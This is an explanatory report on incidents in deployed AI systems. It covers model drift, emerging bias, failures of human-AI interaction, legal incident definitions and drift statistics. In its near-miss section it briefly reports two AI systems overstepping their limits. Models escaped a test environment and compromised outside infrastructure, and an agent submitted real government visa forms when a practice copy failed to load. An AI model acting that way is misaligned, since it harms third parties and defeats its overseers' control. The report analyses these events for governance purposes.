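# Incidents specific to AI systems in use: drift, bias and failures of human-AI interaction

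## How can an AI system fail when its software works?

An AI incident, broadly defined, is an event or series of events that an organisation must record, investigate and act on because an AI system did harm or could have. Legal definitions are often narrower. Some AI incidents resemble those in any other software, such as a server going down or an attacker getting into a database. In others, the code runs as its developers built it and the service responds on time, but people are still harmed because the data reaching the system have changed, its mistakes fall mostly on one group, or staff trust it too much or ignore it. Much of the evidence on these failures comes from health care, where reporting is most developed, but they also occur at banks, public agencies and carmakers.

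Many organisations already have a procedure for IT incidents and will use it for AI incidents too. Whether it works depends on the assumptions behind it.

### The ordinary procedure and its assumption

Incident response begins when a monitoring tool or a person detects that something is wrong. Responders check that the problem is real, sort it by severity, contain the damage, look for the cause and restore normal service. Afterwards the organisation works out what to change. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, groups this work into detecting, responding and recovering, with lessons fed back at every point. NIST's previous model was a cycle that ran from preparation to a final review. It suited a time when most incidents were over in a day or two, but recovery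 now often takes weeks or months.

Google's engineers follow much the same steps for outages. Crume, Cepoi and colleagues add in *Incident Management Guide* that alerts should go off when customers experience a problem, rather than whenever an internal measurement looks odd, and that the review afterwards should be free of blame.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave the standard vocabulary for describing failures. If a programmer puts a decimal point in the wrong place in an interest calculation, that mistake is the fault, the wrong balance it leaves in the database is an error, and the failure occurs when the customer's statement shows that balance. A failure is a transition from correct service to incorrect service, which lasts until someone restores correct service. An incident therefore has a start, an end and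 a cause that an engineer can identify. These definitions are easy to apply when there is a specification to compare the output with.

Security guidance defines incidents even more narrowly. Nelson and colleagues count as an incident an occurrence that endangers information or an information system "without lawful authority", or that violates a law or a security or use policy. All seven of their examples begin with an attacker, so none covers a model whose performance slowly declines without an attack.

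### Why a learned model is different

Developers build a machine-learning model by choosing a type of model and a goal, then running a training procedure that adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs match a set of examples well enough. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour rule by rule, *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) argues, a learned component has no specification, in the traditional sense, that could settle whether a given output is correct, and developers judge instead whether the model mostly fits the problem. In ordinary software, one output that contradicts the specification is a bug, but *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) points out that a classifier that gets one case wrong may have no bug at all, because no statistical model is right every time.

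A hypothetical hospital illustrates how this affects what counts as an incident. The hospital uses a model that warns staff when a patient on a ward is about to deteriorate. The figures are invented and assume that there is one alert per patient and that timely action always helps.

| Each month (invented figures) | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 |
| Of these, patients the model flags | 80 |
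| Patients the model misses | 20 |
| Alerts in all | 320 |
| False alarms | 240 |
| Flagged patients on whom staff act in time | 56 |

The model flags 80% of true cases (its sensitivity), but only one alert in four is correct. Staff act in time on 70% of the correct alerts, so 56 of every 100 patients who are true cases benefit (100 × 0.80 × 0.70).

Under one early definition, each of the 20 misses is an incident. O'Reilly's *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020) counts any behaviour by a model that could cause harm, "expected or not", and then sorts incidents by how well the organisation had prepared and how likely and serious the harm is. The hospital would then have at least 20 incidents a month even while the system performs as well as it did when the hospital accepted it. It would have to rely almost entirely on the sorting to identify the incidents that matter. Most investigations would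 find only that the model misses one patient in five, which everyone already knew.

One missed patient looks the same whether the model is steady or getting worse. Staff can detect a decline only by looking across many patients, and even then chance makes it harder to see. If every deteriorating patient has an independent 80% chance of being flagged, the hospital will have a month with 26 or more misses about once a year through luck alone. Such a month may reflect chance or the start of a real decline, and staff can't tell which from any single patient's record.

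A decline may not have a clear starting date either. O'Reilly describes "model decay", in which results get worse as new data move away from the patterns in the training data, even when engineers maintain the code perfectly. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, gives a hypothetical case in which a lender gradually moves into a new customer segment. Its credit model still scores every application on time and every availability measure looks normal, but the scores fit the new customers less and less well. Shelby calls the service "continuously available and continuously wrong". It is hard to say on which day the service became incorrect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists when a single AI incident begins and ends as an unsolved question, along with how to count harm that one model spreads over many people. *A pragmatic classification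 framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) also notes that individual incident reports cannot capture some types or levels of harm.

Google's advice to alert on what customers experience is less useful at the hospital. Customers notice within minutes when a website goes down, but someone has to go back through the hospital's records to find a patient who deteriorated without a warning.

Describing errors as expected can excuse any failure. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) observes that many experts would call misclassification a feature of machine learning and not a bug, and warns that presenting the resulting harms as unavoidable may make it harder to assign blame. That worry seems right, but older engineering vocabulary already addresses most of it. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a single service failure from a "dependability failure", which occurs when a system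 fails more often or more severely than is acceptable. They also judge failure by the system's purpose rather than its written specification, so a service that meets its specification can still fail. They admit that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable".

So a learned model can still fail, but there is no automatic test for failure. Someone at the hospital has to decide beforehand how many misses are acceptable, and for which patients, and keep a baseline, which is a record of the performance and behaviour that the hospital accepted when the system went into use. Without a baseline, it is hard to refute the excuse that the system was always going to make some mistakes.

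### A precedent from road vehicles

Car engineers have already written a standard for hazards of this sort. The older safety series for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software defect. It assumes that the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as intended. That assumption can be wrong for a car that depends on cameras, which may fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun even when its camera, processor and code have no faults.

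The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addresses this gap in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448. Safety of the intended functionality means the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", where either the specification left something out or the system does not perform well enough under some conditions. The causes ISO lists include an inability to perceive the surroundings correctly, poor robustness when sensor inputs vary, and unexpected decisions by the algorithm. ISO adds that these factors matter particularly for systems that use machine learning.

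The standard also considers the driver's role in failures. Its examples include a driver who is inattentive while using a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed but leaves the driver responsible for watching the road, and a driver who thinks a function is on when it is off. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse of a feature. The 2022 edition added a clause on the period after drivers start using the function, and ISO gives field monitoring of incidents as an example of an activity for that period.

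An insufficiency could be read as a design fault, as ISO concedes in the introduction, but the measures against it are different, which is a good reason to keep the two apart. Engineers find a coding fault by comparing the code with its design, whereas finding a gap in perception means putting the car through enough situations, on the road and in simulation. Some situations will turn up only after the car is sold.

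ISO is still developing the approach. The second edition of its *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026) was a working draft in July. A committee draft, *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, would extend the approach to building-site machines.

"Intended functionality" also needs a definition that covers harms other than road hazards, such as a refused loan. In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) try to provide one for AI systems in general. They write that a single misclassification by a classifier violates the intended functionality in that instance. If this defined an incident, each of the hospital's 20 misses a month would again count as one. More usefully, they suggest that the intended functionality can include a requirement about groups. For example, a tool for screening job applications might have to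 be about as accurate for women as for men. They also cite evidence that standard object-detection models identify light-skinned pedestrians better than dark-skinned ones, which makes unequal accuracy a road safety problem too.

### Drift, bias and human-AI interaction

Drift, bias and failures of human-AI interaction are three ways an AI system can fail while its software works, and there is enough evidence on each to treat them separately. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), a survey of the evidence on health-care AI, collects studies that illustrate each.

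Model drift is a change over time in a deployed model's outputs or performance, whatever the cause. In health care, for example, the patients, the way staff record their data, or the illness itself may have changed. After the US Veterans Health Administration deployed a prediction model nationally, the share of its positive predictions that were correct fell over time and false positives rose.

Bias emergence is a systematic disadvantage to a group that arises, or first becomes visible, after deployment. One population-health algorithm used spending on a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed, and it systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. The algorithm predicted spending, as its developers intended. Researchers discovered the disadvantage only when they compared its scores with patients' actual health.

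Ineffective human-AI interaction is a failure in how people and a system work together. People may accept wrong outputs or ignore right ones. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, advice from an AI model that erred systematically lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce this effect. The study did not measure how often models in hospitals err in that way. In contrast, Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat.

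This last category belongs beside the other two because it can reduce the benefit to patients just as much, as the hospital's figures show. If the model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% and staff respond as before, 42 patients benefit each month instead of 56. The number also falls to 42 if the model stays the same but staff, tired of false alarms, act in time on only 52.5% of the correct alerts. A hospital that checks only the model would miss the second loss.

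The categories overlap, and one can cause another. Shelby's credit model is a case of drift. If the new customers are mostly young, or mostly recent immigrants, it is also a case of bias, because the scores have become unreliable for that group in particular. Bias can also arise from the way staff respond, even if the model has not changed. Suppose half of the 100 deteriorating patients do not speak the staff's language, and the model flags 40 of the 50 patients in each half. Its sensitivity is 80% for both groups. But nurses talk to a patient before they call a doctor, and the conversation takes longer through an interpreter. They act in time on 34 of the 40 flagged patients who share their language and on 22 of the 40 who do not. They still act in time on 56 patients in total, but those who need an interpreter benefit far less from the system. These numbers are invented, like the rest of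 the hospital example, and show only that such a bias is possible, not that it is common.

The three categories do not cover every failure. Shelby also lists models that give different answers to identical inputs, and attackers who hide instructions in the text that a model reads. Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that a correct output can also lead to harm. The hospital's model could be stable and work equally well for every group, and its staff could respond promptly to each correct alert, but the hospital could still harm patients because responding to the alerts requires more intensive-care beds than it has.

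## Which events do laws and incident databases count?

Laws and incident databases differ in which failures they count. Some count an event only if it caused harm, while others also include events that nearly did. EU medical device law counts a decline in performance whether or not it hurt anyone. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, still called "AI incident" an "emerging term" in 2024, as Sidhu and colleagues point out in their comparison of definitions.

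### The main definitions

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, has one of the widest definitions. Its editors accept "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. They can therefore file an event before anyone has proved that the harm occurred or that the system caused it.

AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, also includes events that could have done harm. But its definition requires a "sudden" event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. It therefore doesn't cover a model that slowly gets worse and that staff repair without the public finding out.

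The OECD defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights (including labour and intellectual property rights), property, communities or the environment. Because the definition includes "use" as well as "malfunction", it covers harm from software that is working, and "circumstance or series of events" allows for gradual failures. If an event could have led to harm but didn't, the OECD calls it a hazard.

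Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident". This is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

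The Act has no definition of a plain "incident" and no duty to report one.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines incidents by problems with the product rather than by harm. Under Article 2(64), an incident is "any malfunction or deterioration in the characteristics or performance of a device" on the market. This includes "use-error due to ergonomic features", such as a nurse reading the wrong patient's score because of the screen layout, and inadequate information from the manufacturer. Drift and some failures of human-AI interaction therefore already counted as incidents in European law before the AI Act was drafted. The duty to report individual events to a regulator covers only a narrower class of serious incidents.

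By contrast, the EU's network security directive, NIS 2, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Shelby's drifting credit model would be hard to fit under any of those four properties.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover incidents involving the most advanced models, such as a theft of model weights that results in death or injury. They do not cover everyday failures at a hospital or a bank.

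### The Commission's draft guidance

*Article 73* of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. A provider must report within 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, meaning a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

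Legislators told the Commission to issue guidance on this duty by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that deadline and published a draft on 26 September, with a notice headed *AI Act* (2025). It took comments until 7 November.

The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes a malfunction as any function that does not perform as intended, or a failure to maintain the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Drift is therefore covered when it causes a significant drop in accuracy, but the guidance gives no figure for "significant".

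The Commission's description and its examples don't fit together well. Suppose the provider of the hospital's model states in its documentation that the model flags 80% of deteriorating patients. A model that misses 20 in 100 is performing as stated, so these misses look like normal operation. But each miss is also a misclassification, and the Commission lists misclassifications without any threshold. A misclassification becomes a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four listed results. A model can therefore produce serious incidents every month while performing exactly as documented, and a badly deteriorated model produces none as long as its errors lead to none of those results.

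The test for causation is whether the harm would have happened without the incident or malfunction, and a likely link is enough. The link can also be indirect. The draft guidance has four examples:

- A physician makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision after an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly.
- A lender refuses a loan because a scoring system wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable.
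- A doctor overlooks a condition that would have been easy to identify, because a system classified the patient as low risk.
- An employer considers only the applications that pass an AI check, which has discarded highly qualified people because of their gender or ethnicity.

In every example, a person or an organisation acts on the system's output, and the Commission still treats the system as a cause. That seems right, because many high-risk systems only advise people, and a rule that excluded incidents involving a human decision would exempt most of them.

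In the next paragraph of the draft, the Commission narrows this. It limits causation to systems that people use as intended or misuse in a reasonably foreseeable way, and it excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". But the physician who trusted the wrong image analysis also made an error, so the exclusion is consistent with the examples only if that kind of error is expected. There is a good case that it is, since automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny, is well known. Still, a provider that doesn't want to report can argue that it didn't expect a doctor to skip the check, because its manual told doctors to check every result. The Medical Device Regulation handles this better because it focuses on whether features of the product led to the error. An investigator can examine that, and user errors often start with the design.

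The Commission sets a higher threshold for fundamental rights than the Act's wording does. The Act requires harm to health, property or the environment to be "serious", but sets no such condition for infringements of rights. The Commission still reads the rights clause narrowly, so that providers would report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights). Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region or from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds. It does not define "large scale". A single wrongly refused loan satisfies the causation test, but it is not an injury or a power cut, so it would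 have to qualify as a rights infringement, and one refusal is not large-scale.

If a high-risk system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires its provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because device law covers other incidents. The same limit applies to providers of other listed high-risk systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law, and the Commission applies it to financial firms. Incidents involving a hospital's warning model or a bank's credit model might therefore be reportable under the AI Act only if they meet the large-scale threshold. Article 73 does not cover AI in cars and aircraft.

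### When the duty begins

The reporting duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force. It postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the main obligations that depend on them. These will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

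Legislators did not name Article 73 when they moved these dates, and in September 2026 one widely used online copy of the Act still showed the article's old start date. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it has little effect until the rules that make a system high-risk apply. Latvia's central bank reads the change this way in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for incident reporting. In August 2026 the bank still listed the Commission's guidance as a draft, and a final version does not appear to have followed.

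The Omnibus kept the definition of a serious incident but changed who receives some reports. A company or corporate group that develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it will generally report to the Commission's AI Office instead of national authorities. Legislators also added machinery to the group of products that Article 73 does not cover, and told the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

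The exemption for older systems matters more for drift. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For example, a private employer might buy a CV-sorting tool in early 2027 that the provider never redesigns. If the model then drifts as the applicants change, the provider would have no duty under Article 73 to report any serious incident that results.

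### Three cases

Three invented cases show where the definitions differ. In the first, a hospital reviews its warning model and finds that sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70% over five months. Nurses on their rounds happened to find the patients the model missed, and nobody was harmed. The hospital withdraws the model.

In the second, an employer's CV-sorting tool passes 60 of 200 men to the next stage and 36 of 200 women with similar qualifications.

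In the third, the warning model rates a deteriorating patient as low risk. The doctor accepts the score and cancels a check, and the patient spends an extra week in hospital. The draft guidance counts a prolonged hospital stay as serious harm to health.

| Definition | Drift caught before harm | Selection tool that passes fewer women | Clinician who accepts a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Counts if patients came close to harm | Counts once someone alleges harm | Counts |
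| AIAAIC | Falls out: neither sudden nor public | Doubtful: it may become public, but it is hardly sudden | Counts only if it becomes public |
| OECD | Falls out: a hazard, because no harm followed | Counts if the gap violates human rights or breaches a law protecting basic or labour rights | Counts: use of the system led to harm |
| EU AI Act, as the draft guidance reads it | Falls out: a malfunction without serious harm | Counts if the gap breaches EU equality law on a large scale | A serious incident unless the doctor's error was "unexpected", but device law takes the report |
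| EU Medical Device Regulation | Counts: performance deteriorated | Falls out: not a medical device | Counts if the model malfunctioned or its design misled the doctor |

Definitions that require actual harm exclude a drifting model until it causes some. A hospital that checks its model often and catches the decline early has no incident under the OECD's definition or the AI Act's. Another hospital that never checks will eventually have a serious one. In a sense, this rewards the less careful hospital, because its record will look more informative.

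Anyone with the data can measure that the selection tool passed 30% of the men and 18% of the women, but whether the gap is unlawful is a legal question that a court may take years to answer. Article 73 sets a somewhat lower threshold, since a provider has to report once it finds a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, but there still has to be an infringement that the system is linked to. The rejected women can't see how the men fared, so they may never make the allegation that would put the case into the AI Incident Database.

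An incident's apparent scale also depends on how many employers' results are counted. At one employer, 24 more women would have reached the next stage if the tool had passed them at the same rate as men, and few people would call that a large-scale interference with fundamental rights. If 500 employers use the tool with the same result, 12,000 women are affected. Only the provider is likely to see that total, and only if the employers share their figures.

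For the clinician, the outcome depends on whether the wrong score was one of the model's expected misses. A model that still meets its stated 80% sensitivity has not deteriorated, and it is debatable whether a single low score is a malfunction under device law. If the screen showed the score in a reassuring green with no indication of uncertainty, the hospital could instead point to use error due to ergonomic features. If the display was also fine, it remains unclear whether the event is an incident under the Medical Device Regulation, even though a patient was seriously harmed after a doctor relied on the model.

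### The dispute over near misses

The drifting model in the first case is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The sharpest disagreement in this field is probably over whether definitions should include near misses.

The argument for including near misses is that harm depends partly on luck. If the nurses had been busy elsewhere, the hospital's model would have been just as bad, but the hospital would have learned this through harm to patients. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries formally track near misses to detect problems, and that no widely adopted equivalent exists for AI. They also describe a 2025 proposal by Dixon and Frase for mandatory incident reporting, which starts from the OECD's definition but treats near misses as incidents.

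The Commission has the opposite worry. It defends the Act's focus on serious incidents because this filters out a "flow of information on incidents that do not require any action or awareness" from authorities. The hospital's figures show that this fear is reasonable. Suppose that 17 of the 20 patients whom the model misses in a normal month come to no harm because a nurse notices in time. If each case is a reportable near miss, the hospital sends 204 reports a year, and a hundred such hospitals send 20,400. An official would learn very little from these reports, since they all concern a model that works as promised, and might overlook the few other reports that mattered.

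Recent events at AI developers have strengthened the case for a lower threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, which receives reports about the most capable general-purpose models under a separate rule. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this event was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, California officials said that the event did not meet their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. For a loss of control over a model, that threshold is death or bodily injury. GovAI adds that voluntary investigations of such events produced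 concrete lessons, and that the public learned of the events through independent research and disclosures, not through the reporting rules.

A clearer near miss came to light in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. The White House's AI task force still said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process.

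These were striking, one-off events, and reports of them would not have overwhelmed anyone. They don't show that a regulator should be told about every patient whom a nurse found in time. The risk of too many reports is a strong argument against reporting each harmless error, but a weak one against reporting a measured decline, because the fall from 80% to 70% is one finding, however many patients it affected.

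The Commission's worry also concerns only what is reported to the authorities. A hospital can define incidents more broadly than the law does, and it can record and investigate a near miss without telling any regulator. But with a narrow legal threshold, others lose the chance to learn from such events. If the hospital withdraws its model and says nothing, the next hospital with the same model has to discover the decline for itself, and its nurses may be less likely to notice it.

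### One incident or many?

Treating a decline as one finding is a choice about how to count. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a failure that recurs, or that appears in many separate places, is one incident or many. They leave the question open, though the answer greatly affects the totals.

Suppose the model's sensitivity at the hospital fell by two percentage points a month for five months, from 80% to 70%. With 100 deteriorating patients a month, the model missed 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 of them, or 130 in all. At its old sensitivity it would have missed about 100. The hospital could report 130 incidents, one for each missed patient, or a single incident that lasted five months. It could also report only the 30 extra misses, but nobody can tell which of the 130 patients those were. If ten hospitals have the same experience with the same model, the total is 1,300 counting every missed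 patient, 300 counting only the extra misses, ten counting one incident per hospital, or one counting a single incident for the model.

The choice can even determine whether the drift legally caused a harm. If by the fifth month the model misses ten patients in addition to the 20 it would always have missed, and one of these 30 patients dies, there is a one-in-three chance that the drift was responsible for the miss. Under the draft guidance, a malfunction is a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. A one-in-three chance does not meet this test for any of the 30 patients, even though the drift led to ten of the misses. Drift would be the probable cause of any given miss only if sensitivity dropped below 60%, which would mean that the misses had more than doubled.

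The result is different if each misclassification is treated as the malfunction. Staff at the hospital act in time on 70% of correct alerts, so a correct alert would probably have saved the patient, and the missed alert counts as a cause. A provider can therefore show causation by reporting one patient at a time, but may not be able to if it accurately describes the problem as a gradual decline. The decline may still qualify under Article 73, which requires only "the reasonable likelihood" of a link, and one in three might be enough. The Commission could settle this by adding an example of drift to the final guidance.

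Existing definitions offer a few ways to group events. The OECD's "series of events" allows one incident to cover all five months. The AI Act's "widespread infringement" can also join separate harms, if the same operator commits the same unlawful practice at the same time in at least three member states. But it applies only to breaches of EU law that protects people's interests, and the Commission adds that the infringement must also be a serious incident in its own right. No similar rule groups the patients missed when one model's performance declines in ten hospitals.

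It is probably most practical to count both the failures that need a separate investigation and the people affected, estimating the number of people where they can't be identified individually. For the ten hospitals, the first count might be a single fault in how the model handles new laboratory equipment. Reporting only "one incident" would make a decline that reached 300 patients look trivial, while reporting only "1,300 incidents" would suggest that there are 1,300 things to fix.

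Recording repeated failures as separate but linked incidents preserves the history of attempted repairs. If the provider retrains the model in March and the same decline returns in November, a single continuing incident would hide that someone thought the problem was solved, while two unlinked incidents would hide that the repair failed.

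## What is drift, and when does it become an incident?

The hospital in the earlier examples knew that its model's sensitivity had fallen from 80% to 70%. In practice, a hospital is more likely to notice a vaguer change, such as an older patient population or more alerts than last year. It then has to work out whether the model is doing worse and whether that matters.

### What can change

Let X stand for a model's inputs, such as a patient's age, pulse and blood tests, and Y for the outcome it predicts, such as deterioration within a day. Data drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs. The patient population may get older, or, for a model that reads scans, a new scanner may produce sharper images. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. After a new treatment arrives, patients with the same pulse and blood tests may deteriorate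 less often. The overall frequency of the outcome, P(Y), can also change, as it did when COVID-19 raised the number of pneumonia cases.

These definitions follow *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the consensus of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA. The group included regulators, clinicians, data scientists and people from industry. The paper calls a change in P(Y) "target drift".

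P(Y) depends on the other two quantities, so a change in either one can change it. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients a month (the figures are again invented).

| Situation | Lower-risk patients | Higher-risk patients | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 800, of whom 5% deteriorate | 200, of whom 30% deteriorate | 100 |
| Routine operations cancelled | 600, of whom 5% deteriorate | 400, of whom 30% deteriorate | 150 |
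| Better treatment introduced | 800, of whom 5% deteriorate | 200, of whom 20% deteriorate | 80 |

Cancelling operations causes data drift by leaving the ward with sicker patients. A model that estimated each patient's risk correctly before still does. The better treatment causes concept drift. The patients look the same as before, but the risk for the sicker ones has fallen to 20%, and the model still estimates it at 30%.

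One event can cause both. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) describe a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody for marketing purposes, every customer gains an enquiry, and many look riskier although their actual risk hasn't changed. They say this does not really affect accuracy. That is hard to accept, because the model would overestimate the risk of every customer whom the extra enquiry pushed above two.

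The MHRA's group also counts a change in a model's alert threshold as concept drift. This is a loose use of the term, because moving the threshold changes the number of alerts but not the patients or their risks. A threshold change fits better with other deliberate changes to the system, including a supplier's.

Drift can be sudden, gradual or seasonal. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a sudden case from breast screening, in which a software update to the mammography equipment subtly altered the images. In a retrospective evaluation, an unchanged AI system then recommended recalling three times as many women. Gradual drift has slower causes, such as an ageing population. As a rough guide, the group suggests days or weeks for sudden drift and five to ten years for gradual drift. The hospital's decline, at two percentage points a month for five months, falls between the two.

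Seasonal drift comes back every year. A ward that fills up with respiratory infections each winter will seem to have drifted if the hospital compares January with July, so it is better to compare January with the previous January. Comparing each month with the one before can hide a slow decline, because a model that loses two points of sensitivity a month never looks much worse than it did last month. To see the decline, the hospital has to keep comparing the model's performance with the baseline from when the system went into use.

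### Measuring a change in the inputs

Inputs are the easiest thing to monitor because they are available as soon as the model runs. Banks commonly use the population stability index, which compares the share of people in each of several bands at two points in time:

index = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

For example, suppose that a hospital's patients get older.

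| Age band | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new / old) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| 40 to 59 | 30% | 25% | −0.05 | −0.182 | 0.009 |
| 60 to 74 | 30% | 35% | +0.05 | +0.154 | 0.008 |
| 75 and over | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.127 |

The index is about 0.127. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no contribution is negative and changes in different bands can't cancel out. But the index doesn't show which way the population moved. If the pattern were reversed and the patients had become younger, with shares of 30%, 35%, 25% and 10%, the index would be the same, although the effect on a model that predicts deterioration might be very different.

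By custom, an index below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. These cut-offs have little basis. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to an example in a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis, who did not tie them to any particular size of shift or to the sample size. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018), Yurdakul objects that banks use the cut-offs without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes.

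The index depends heavily on sample size. If the population has not changed, it averages roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of people. With ten bands and 50 people, that is 9/50, or 0.18, so a bank following the custom would typically investigate an unchanged population. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, 24% of such samples exceeded 0.25, compared with fewer than 1% of samples of 100 people.

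Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a population that had shifted by an amount equal to an index of 0.1. For samples of 50 people in ten bands, the index exceeded 0.25 in 55% of cases. For samples of 500, it almost never did. This result for large samples was correct, because a true index of 0.1 calls for an investigation at most on the customary scale, but Potgieter and colleagues treat it as a failure to detect a moderate shift. The problem is that a bank with few customers and a bank with many would respond differently to the same change.

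A conventional significance test takes account of sample size, but in a large sample even a tiny change can be statistically significant. With a million people in four age bands, moving one person in a thousand from one band to another is enough. Du Pisanie and colleagues conclude that the rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically, but that the large samples common in banking also cast doubt on p-values.

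Potgieter and colleagues suggest deciding beforehand how large a shift is tolerable, such as five percentage points in any band, and then testing whether the real shift is larger. In the age example, two bands moved by ten points. This method is an improvement because it requires somebody to decide what size of change matters. But the tolerance applies to the patients' ages, and the hospital also needs to know what happened to the predictions.

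### Harmless changes and hidden ones

Several studies have compared changes in a model's inputs with changes in its performance, and often one changed without the other. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took between 2016 and 2020. The researchers tracked the accuracy of a classifier that checked each image for 14 findings, alongside three drift detectors that need no confirmed diagnoses. They measured accuracy mainly by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to one without it.

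When COVID-19 arrived, the detector that combined the images with the classifier's outputs registered the change after some delay, while the classifier's AUROC hardly moved. The labels for the 14 findings came from a scheme that predates COVID-19, so the steady AUROC shows that the classifier could still recognise the old findings, but not that it was adequate for patients with the new disease.

Kore and colleagues also created artificial drift by adding extra patients of one kind to samples of 4,000 images. The combined detector detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but inpatients or patients over 65 had to increase by 30% before the result was significant. They could not explain the difference. The detector found a 40% increase in men in samples of 4,000 images but missed every increase they tried in samples of 500. A small X-ray department might need months to take 4,000 images.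 Whether an alarm goes off therefore depends heavily on which patients changed and how many images the hospital has, and neither measures how much the change matters.

A neural network turns an X-ray into a long list of internal numbers, from which it calculates its answers. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered those numbers in a way that could not affect the answers. A monitor on the internal numbers raised the alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs never did.

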